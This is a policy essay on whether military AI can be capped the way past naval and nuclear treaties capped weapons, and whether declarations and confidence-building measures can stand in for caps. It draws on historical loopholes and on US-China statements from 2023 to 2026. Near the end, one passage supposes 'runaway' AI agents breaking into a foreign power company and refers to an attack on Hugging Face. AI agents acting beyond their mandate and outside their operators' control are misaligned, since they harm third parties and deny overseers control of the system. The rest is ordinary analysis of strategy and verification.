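In 1923 Japan began building four cruisers of 10,000 tons, and the British naval staff recommended seventeen. The US Navy's senior advisers asked for sixteen, and in 1924 Congress authorised eight. By the end of 1926, Congressman Thomas Butler expected Britain to have 54 cruisers by 1931, Japan 27 and the United States 25, according to *The American Navy*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. The British cruisers would total 340,000 tons, about two-thirds the tonnage of Britain's battleships, which were capped.

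The navies would have built some of these cruisers even without the treaty, so not all of them show competition moving to the unlisted weapon. Fanning notes that American planners had proposed ten 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920, partly because a new British class had impressed them. A Japanese programme of the same year included twelve cruisers. Coolidge (1927), in *Special Message to Congress on Naval Armament Limitation Negotiations*, expected competition to spread to the unlisted ships "sooner or later" but did not believe it had begun. The treaty probably affected the design of cruisers more than the decision to build them. Time reported in 1927 that the limit on size had produced a new type of "super-cruiser".

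The London Naval Treaty closed the gap in 1930, allowing Japan 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers and 100,450 tons of light ones (Ramold 2022, *London Naval Treaty*). It also closed a smaller gap in the 1922 treaty, which had counted only aircraft carriers above 10,000 tons. In 1929 Japan had begun building one designed to weigh about 8,000 tons. The 1930 treaty's definition covered carriers of any size (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

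But the 1930 treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan soon built torpedo boats just small enough to qualify. They carried so many weapons for their size that one capsized in 1934. States can exploit a definition as easily as a missing category. If a treaty capped the number of drones above a certain weight, State B would build drones just under that weight.

The Washington treaty also offers some encouragement, because it shows that negotiators can put a weapon on the list before anyone has shown how much it matters. The treaty described all existing aircraft carriers as "experimental" but capped them anyway, and twenty years later carriers decided the Battle of Midway. Listing a weapon early may even be easier, because no military depends on it yet.

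### Warheads and bombers after SALT I

SALT I, the forerunner of SALT II, produced an agreement on nuclear missiles in May 1972. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits on launchers. The bomber figures in the table come from *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), and the warhead figures are Pentagon estimates compiled by the Federation of American Scientists.

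| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited:** silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| **Limited:** missile tubes on submarines | 656 | 740 |
| **Not limited:** long-range bombers, 1972 | About 400 | About 140 |
| **Not limited:** warheads, mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| **Not limited:** warheads, January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

Each side could add submarine tubes, up to 710 and 950, if it retired the same number of older launchers. The total number of launchers therefore could not grow, but the two countries' warheads almost doubled, from 8,200 to 16,000. (Estimates for 1972 vary. A White House letter of that June gave the Soviet Union 3,700 warheads.)

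Much of this growth came from multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. They were no surprise either, since the United States had begun testing them in 1968. In 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, argued for banning them. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) takes its title from Smith's warning about what happens when a treaty leaves weapons out.

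President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, wanted to keep MIRVs because the United States was ahead. Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last through the five-year agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too. The Soviet Union began deploying them in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Kissinger had identified the weapon that mattered but overestimated how much the United States would gain from leaving it unlimited.

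Negotiators also left bombers out of SALT I deliberately. The American lead in bombers helped offset the higher Soviet limits on missiles, and American officials did not want to endanger the agreement by raising another dispute. SALT II would have put bombers and missile launchers under a joint ceiling of 2,400, later reduced to 2,250, according to the treaty text on the American Presidency Project website. But it came seven years after SALT I and never took effect.

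*SALT II*, the OSD Historical Office's official Pentagon history, concludes that limiting launchers without limiting MIRVs made the arms race worse. That may be right, but the number of American warheads was already growing before the agreement, from 4,000 at the end of 1970 to 5,700 by mid-1972.

SALT I did not cap accuracy either. Firmage and Henry, in *Vladivostok and Beyond*, give a common formula for a warhead's ability to destroy a protected target such as a missile silo:

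K = Y^(2/3) ÷ CEP²

Y is the explosive power, and CEP is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. Doubling the explosive power multiplies K by about 1.6, while halving the distance multiplies it by four. A state could therefore gain more from better guidance than from a bigger bomb, without adding launchers. AI could similarly make missiles or drones more effective even if a treaty limits their number.

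By the late 1970s, many Americans feared that accurate Soviet MIRVs could destroy most of their land-based missiles in a surprise attack. But analysts at the National Security Council had pointed out in 1972 that American submarines could still retaliate. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) disputes that the danger was real. MIRVs gave neither side a way to win, but they made the arms race more expensive and gave both sides more reason to strike first in a crisis.

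The gaps in both treaties came more from disagreement and self-interest than from a lack of foresight. State A and State B would face the same difficulty, since each would want to leave out the domain in which it leads. AI could still bring more surprises than ships or missiles did, because a state can develop software in months without building anything visible to satellites.

Such surprises are limited because, as Dumbacher points out, an information technology has a military effect only when somebody connects it to hardware or infrastructure. Dumbacher thinks even artificial general intelligence could cause a strategic surprise only if armed forces built it into their capabilities. That usually takes time, although a drone that already has a fast processor needs only a software update.

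### Six candidates

How much an AI system must achieve to be decisive depends on the enemy. It would probably have to remove a nuclear-armed country's ability to retaliate, but it might only have to win the first few battles against a country without nuclear weapons.

**Cyber-attack** could blind State A's radar and cut off its commanders just as State B's aircraft take off. The best evidence that such an attack would not be decisive comes from Ukraine. On the day of the full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's armed forces relied on, but Ukraine kept fighting. Russia did not have today's AI, though, so this shows only that one serious attack by human hackers was not decisive.

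**Finding submarines** is a stronger candidate for the list, because submarines carry the nuclear missiles that are hardest to destroy. Suppose State A has eight of them at sea, and State B's AI gives it a 90% chance of locating each one at the moment of attack. If the chances are independent, State B has only a 43% chance (0.9^8) of locating all eight. It would need almost a 99% chance of finding each submarine to have a 90% chance of finding them all. A single surviving submarine could carry 20 missiles. But Britain normally keeps only one missile submarine at sea, so a 90% chance of finding it would be a grave threat. A breakthrough might also expose every submarine at once, in which case the chances would not be independent. Even then, State B would need microphones or other sensors across a large part of the ocean.

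**Missile defence** matters most in combination with a first strike. If State A fires 1,000 warheads and State B stops 95% of them, 50 get through. If State B has already destroyed 900 on the ground, State A can fire only 100, and five get through. AI might help by telling warheads from decoys and by assigning interceptors to targets. But five nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe for State B, and State A could add more decoys. State B would also need many interceptors and large radars, which is why the missile defence treaty that accompanied SALT I restricted radars. Firmage and Henry explain that the radars of the time were too big to hide and took longer to build than the other parts of a defence system.

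**Command and planning** software could coordinate thousands of units and change a plan within seconds, before the enemy's staff had worked out what happened. But a better plan still requires enough soldiers and ammunition to carry it out. In 1941 decoded messages gave Britain much of Germany's plan to invade Crete, but Britain still lost the island. Faster planning would help most when the two sides were otherwise evenly matched.

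**Persuasion** could in principle win a war without fighting, if AI convinced officers to disobey or a population to give up. Dumbacher describes a related danger, in which fake material reaches intelligence analysts or a president's staff, or leaders stop trusting reliable sources. The evidence so far is reassuring. In March 2022, hackers released a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, and it had no visible effect. But the video was crude, and a private campaign aimed at a few generals would be much harder to recognise.

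**Weapons research** is the most troubling candidate, because it could create weapons that are not on anyone's list. State B might use AI to design a new sensor, explosive or pathogen while obeying every cap. Physical weapons usually take years to develop and field. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, after an enormous industrial effort. AI could shorten the design work more easily than the construction and testing. Those later steps are less of a safeguard against a pathogen or malicious software, because neither needs a large factory.

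Missile defence and submarine detection are the most plausible ways to take away a nuclear state's ability to retaliate, and both depend on large equipment that a treaty could name. The other four uses are harder to define and to see. A program that can plan a whole campaign or run a broad research project needs many different skills, so a ban on general AI might stop states from developing it. But the ban would not remove the general models that armed forces already had.

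### A list that experts can amend

The treaty could begin with an imperfect list and let a technical body add to it. The Washington treaty provided for a conference on new technology as soon as possible after its first eight years, which would be far too slow for AI.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quicker procedure for updating its schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. None of the Novichoks was on the schedules. In November 2019, the convention's members agreed to add them, the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect in 1997. The addition came into force in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

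A list is easy to verify because inspectors know what they are looking for. How quickly new uses can be added to it depends mainly on the voting rule. If every member has a veto, State B can block any addition that would make it give up a lead. If a majority can overrule it, State B may refuse to sign or withdraw. Negotiators could partly solve this by letting an addition take effect provisionally for a year while the two sides discuss it, but State B might object to that too.

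### A clause for new kinds of weapon

The negotiators of the missile-defence treaty worried about "exotic" systems, such as lasers, that might one day replace interceptors. Firmage and Henry describe an American proposal of July 1971 to forbid everything the agreement did not allow. It was not well received, and the two sides agreed instead to refer such systems to a joint commission once they became possible substitutes for existing ones.

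This left room for dispute. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted a missile shield based partly on lasers in space, claimed the treaty allowed it to develop and test such systems. New START had a similar weakness. If one side thought the other was developing a new kind of strategic weapon, it could raise the matter in the treaty's commission. Russia unveiled a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018 and said the treaty did not cover them.

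A clause of this type is broadly worded, but inspectors have nothing to check until somebody notices the weapon and both sides agree on what it is. The rejected American proposal would have been stricter because it put the burden on the state with the new weapon. Such a rule would be unworkable for military AI in general, because an army that develops 200 new software tools a year will not ask a rival state's permission for each one. It might work for a small class of systems, such as any new AI designed to track or intercept the other side's nuclear forces.

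### A ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or research, and has it only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, covers even chemicals that nobody has invented yet. It made the Novichoks illegal as weapons long before states added them to the convention's schedules of controlled chemicals.

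The schedules still matter because inspectors use them to decide where to look. A country may have no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest schedule, which now includes the Novichoks. Quantity is also good evidence of purpose, since no hospital or laboratory needs 50 tonnes of nerve agent.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans weapons by purpose, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it.

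State A and State B could similarly ban any AI intended to take away the other's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Neither could then claim that a new method was legal because it was missing from a list. But the ban would have to separate one military purpose from another, and the quantity of software is little evidence of its purpose. State B could say, perhaps truthfully, that its sonar software protects merchant ships from attack submarines, but the software would find missile submarines just as well.

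### A limit on all military computing

A limit on the chips that armed forces may use would not need a list of uses. It would most restrict activities that use a lot of computation, such as running thousands of hacking agents or a large research programme, and these are among the hardest to define in advance. It would hardly affect sonar software and other narrow systems, which need very few chips.

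Inspectors could count the chips but would struggle to tell which ones were doing military work, the same problem they would have with a limit on military training runs. State B's armed forces could also rent time on civilian computers, and a limit that covered those computers would restrict far more than the military.

| Remedy | Does it cover unforeseen uses? | How precisely can inspectors check it? |
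|---|---|---|
| List that experts can amend | Only after members agree to add them | Precisely for equipment, poorly for software |
| Clause for new kinds of weapon | In principle, but states can dispute what is new | Hardly at all until somebody finds the weapon |
| Ban defined by purpose | Yes | Poorly, unless equipment reveals the purpose |
| Limit on all military computing | Yes, if they need many chips | Well for chips, poorly for who is using them |

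The most promising model for AI is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which combines a broad ban on a purpose with a list for inspectors that members can amend. The ban could cover attempts to remove an adversary's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the list could name underwater sensor networks, large radars and interceptors. The list would still miss a purely digital attack on the adversary's nuclear command, because such an attack needs no special equipment.

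Negotiators would also have to decide how complete the list should be before they sign. Coolidge faced this question when some governments refused to limit one kind of force without limiting land, sea and air forces together. He thought waiting for a universal plan would lead to deadlock, so he proposed a separate agreement on the unlisted ships. The naval conference that followed in 1927 also failed, but Fanning credits it with helping prepare the way for the 1930 agreement on cruisers.

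## Can declarations and confidence-building measures replace caps?

State A and State B can set up a hotline, announce their exercises in advance or promise to leave certain decisions to people without first agreeing on a list of decisive weapons. Such steps are confidence-building measures if they reduce mistrust without limiting arms. They are meant to prevent wars that neither side wants. CNAS (2021) based its proposals for military AI on all countries' shared interest in preventing such inadvertent wars. Brookings adds a second aim, limiting the harm to civilians if an AI-powered crisis happens anyway.

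Declarations and confidence-building measures can't replace caps for a government that fears a deliberate attack. A rival could answer every hotline call and still build 100,000 autonomous drones. But these measures can deal with accidents and misunderstandings, which caps might not prevent.

### What an advance warning tells a rival

Suppose State A launches 2,000 drones near its border with State B 100 times over several years. Ninety-nine launches are exercises and one is an attack. If State A announces nothing, State B faces a 1% chance of attack each time.

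Now suppose State A announces 95 of the exercises in advance. State B can stay calm during those and reserve its alarm for the five unannounced launches. One of those five is the attack, so the chance that any given unannounced launch is the attack rises to 20%.

Announcing exercises works only if State A doesn't announce an attack as one. If it does, one of the 96 announced launches is an attack, and when State B gets a warning, the chance that the attack is real is again about 1%. Observers at the exercise would make this deception harder because they might notice live ammunition and field hospitals, but they would not notice a change in the drones' software.

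### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and their aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with two Soviet ships in two days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow in May 1972, the day before they signed SALT I. Under the agreement, ships following the other navy had to stay far enough away not to endanger it. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each side had to give several days' warning of activities that could endanger shipping, and naval officers met every year to review complaints.

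The agreement seems to have worked. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the fall, but the agreement also lasted through the hostile early 1980s. It didn't end dangerous behaviour altogether, and in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

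The agreement did not limit either fleet. This was part of its appeal, because neither navy had to give up a ship or admit an inspector. Lehman praised it while trying to expand the US Navy to 600 ships.

The CNAS study by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement for autonomous systems similar to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It could help if two navies' uncrewed boats met in a disputed strait. But the 1972 agreement set no minimum distance and relied on captains to judge what was safe. An autonomous boat would need a rule that engineers could program, such as staying 500 metres away, and each navy would have to know how the other's boats would react.

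### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document does something similar for armies in Europe and the former Soviet Union. States adopted the first version in 1990 and the current one in 2011. It is a political commitment, not a treaty. The 57 participating states exchange information about their forces every year. They announce exercises of 9,000 or more troops at least 42 days in advance and invite observers to those with 13,000 or more. Each state must also accept up to three inspections a year.

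Russia found ways around the Vienna Document's thresholds. It announced that its 2017 Zapad exercise with Belarus would involve 12,700 troops, just under the number that required observers, though several Western governments expected far more. Russia also held large snap exercises, which the document exempts from advance notice if the troops themselves get no warning.

In February 2022 Ukraine used the document to ask Russia about the troops massing near its border. Russia did not answer within the required 48 hours and invaded later that month. Its silence was a kind of warning, like an unannounced launch in the example above, but the document gave Ukraine no way to stop the attack. The document had worked better when governments wanted to reassure each other.

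### Declarations on military AI

Governments have made several declarations about military AI since 2023. None has inspections, reporting that others can check, or penalties.

| Declaration | Supporters | Main commitment | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Use military AI responsibly | Russia, which was not invited |
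| US-led Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Review, test and supervise military AI | China, Russia, India |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | Keep human control of nuclear decisions, among other principles | China, Russia |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | Keep human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Russia |
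| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | Twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons | United States, China |

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the most detailed of the American efforts. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* counts it among existing confidence-building measures. The declaration's supporters promise legal reviews of AI weapons, oversight by senior officials, and training so that operators don't trust the software too much. They also promise to test systems throughout their life cycles and to keep the ability to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. An early version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version left this out.

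If State A followed every point of the declaration, its drones would probably cause fewer accidents, but its rival could not confirm that it had run the tests. The United States had already adopted many of these practices in its own rules, so signing required few changes.

The declarations of The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both supported the 2023 call to action in The Hague, but only the United States supported the Seoul blueprint, and neither signed in A Coruña. There, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible rules but don't want to restrict themselves while their rivals remain unrestricted.

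The change of American government in 2025 probably mattered more than the texts becoming more specific, since the A Coruña principles were still voluntary and fairly general. Bruun and colleagues report that in December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a resolution on military AI, whose main practical step was three days of informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Since they opposed even informal talks, they are probably not close to accepting a cap.

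### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The one-sentence affirmation took a year of difficult diplomacy, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

The statement is close to a functional limit because it describes a decision that AI may not take, but it is narrow. Suppose State A's warning software wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles and recommends an immediate counterstrike, and the president has ten minutes to decide. If the president approves the launch, a human has made the decision, but mostly on the basis of the software's false report and recommendation. Checking even this narrow promise would mean looking inside the other country's nuclear command system, and neither government explained how that could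 be done.

The statement may still be useful. Both governments probably want humans to make this decision anyway, so neither has much reason to cheat. The statement also gives officials who oppose automation something to cite in arguments at home. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has urged all nuclear-armed states to make the same commitment.

### The incident channel of September 2026

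According to Lawfare, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed to a dialogue on AI in November 2023, but their governments held only one formal meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to try again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal kept chip export controls out of the discussion. That probably made the proposal easier to agree on, since the controls are the main American tool for slowing Chinese AI.

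The official texts from Xi's visit to Washington that month are very short. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides would set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) contains the same commitments but calls the technology "super intelligence".

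The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw such working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two presidents. The memorandum could matter more to State A and State B than the AI channel, because an incident between two drone fleets would be a military crisis whether or not anyone called it an AI incident.

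*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology written as the visit ended, reports that the visit produced no formal AI agreement. It argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first crisis. The record of existing hotlines supports this argument. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, even though the two countries had a hotline.

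The new channel would be most useful in an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face. If runaway American agents broke into a Chinese power company, an early call might convince Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. To be believed, Washington might have to share logs or the agents' instructions, which could reveal how the models work.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, by mid-November, public statements still had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

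### The Shenzhen statement

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, AsiaOne reports.

In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control, but the account contains nothing specific about military decisions. Neither government appears to have published a joint text, so the main evidence for the military promise is an interview with the American treasury secretary.

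China may well accept Bessent's version, which fits what Xi said. But the two governments have used the same words to mean different things before. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and concluded that this happened with "strategic stability", the term both used to describe their relationship after the Beijing summit in May.

Bessent's own wording also varied, from requiring human involvement in "any" military decision to saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Suppose a general in State A orders 10,000 autonomous drones to cross the border, and the drones then choose all their own targets. State A has kept the second promise, and a loose version of the first, because a human was involved in launching the operation. The experts in Geneva, by contrast, have spent years discussing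 who selects each target.

Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans in charge of military AI would rule out an AI system starting a war by itself, which is worthwhile. It would not slow the competition, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out in late November that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

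### Preparation or substitute?

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), written shortly before the Shenzhen summit, argues that the September measures would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power. They also have no verification or enforcement. Lonergan therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, not arms control, a standard that only requires them to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

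Some people prefer these measures because they limit little. The CNAS article on Trump and Xi recommends steps that would prevent accidents without "unrealistic constraints" on military technology. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American think tank, goes further and calls it a category error to apply arms control's counts and caps to AI. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories and talent. It also suggests that China would gain from slowing everyone else down while it catches up.

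If NIPP is right, effective caps were never available, so declarations can't replace them. This view is reasonable for hacking software, but not for seabed microphones or large radars, which inspectors can count.

Supporters of caps have reason to worry about declarations. A president who has already announced that humans will control military AI may feel less pressure to negotiate anything stricter, and a vague promise can make a rival look safer than it is. On the other hand, officials who have never discussed a drone accident are unlikely to agree on how to count drones for a cap. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* raises a problem for both views. Confidence-building between the United States and China first has to overcome the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other, so the measures need some of the trust they are supposed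 to create.

### When soft measures became binding

The best example of confidence-building measures preparing the way for arms limits comes from Europe. In 1975, 35 states agreed in Helsinki to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops, usually 21 days ahead, with the option of inviting observers. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. The Soviet Union accepted much more intrusive inspections in the INF Treaty that December, and the CFE Treaty followed in 1990.

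The Stockholm rules gave both sides practice at admitting inspectors, and neither came to serious harm. But Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms probably mattered more, since the Soviet Union had resisted inspections for decades before them. The first 11 years of voluntary notices produced no limits on conventional forces.

A promise not to put nuclear weapons in orbit became binding more quickly. Both superpowers said they did not intend to do so, and neither much wanted such weapons. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on states to refrain, and in 1967 the Outer Space Treaty made this a legal ban.

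Other confidence-building measures never led to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement more than 50 years ago, but no treaty on the size of their navies followed. The Soviet Union proposed naval limits in the 1980s, but the United States was ahead at sea and refused. Under the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, more than 140 states promise to show restraint on ballistic missiles and give advance notice of launches. The code is still voluntary, and China and Iran have not joined.

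Unverified promises have occasionally reduced arms directly. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, yet both countries withdrew thousands of weapons. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and both governments feared that Moscow would lose control of its warheads. American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete its cuts, and without inspections neither side could settle the dispute.

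The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without agreeing on inspections. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out more than 50 tests by early November. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not start a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. The three countries still agreed on a binding partial ban in 1963, but the failure of the informal halt showed how much a state can gain by preparing in secret while others rely on a promise.

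Soft measures led to limits when both sides were already willing to give something up. Neither the United States nor China seems willing to do that with military AI in 2026. The steps they have taken also resemble the Incidents at Sea agreement more than the Stockholm rules, because they provide for talks but not visits. The planned exchange of methods for testing models comes closest to giving inspectors practice. A better equivalent of the Minsk visit would be for each army to invite the other's officers to a large drone exercise, where they could at least count the aircraft and the people controlling them.
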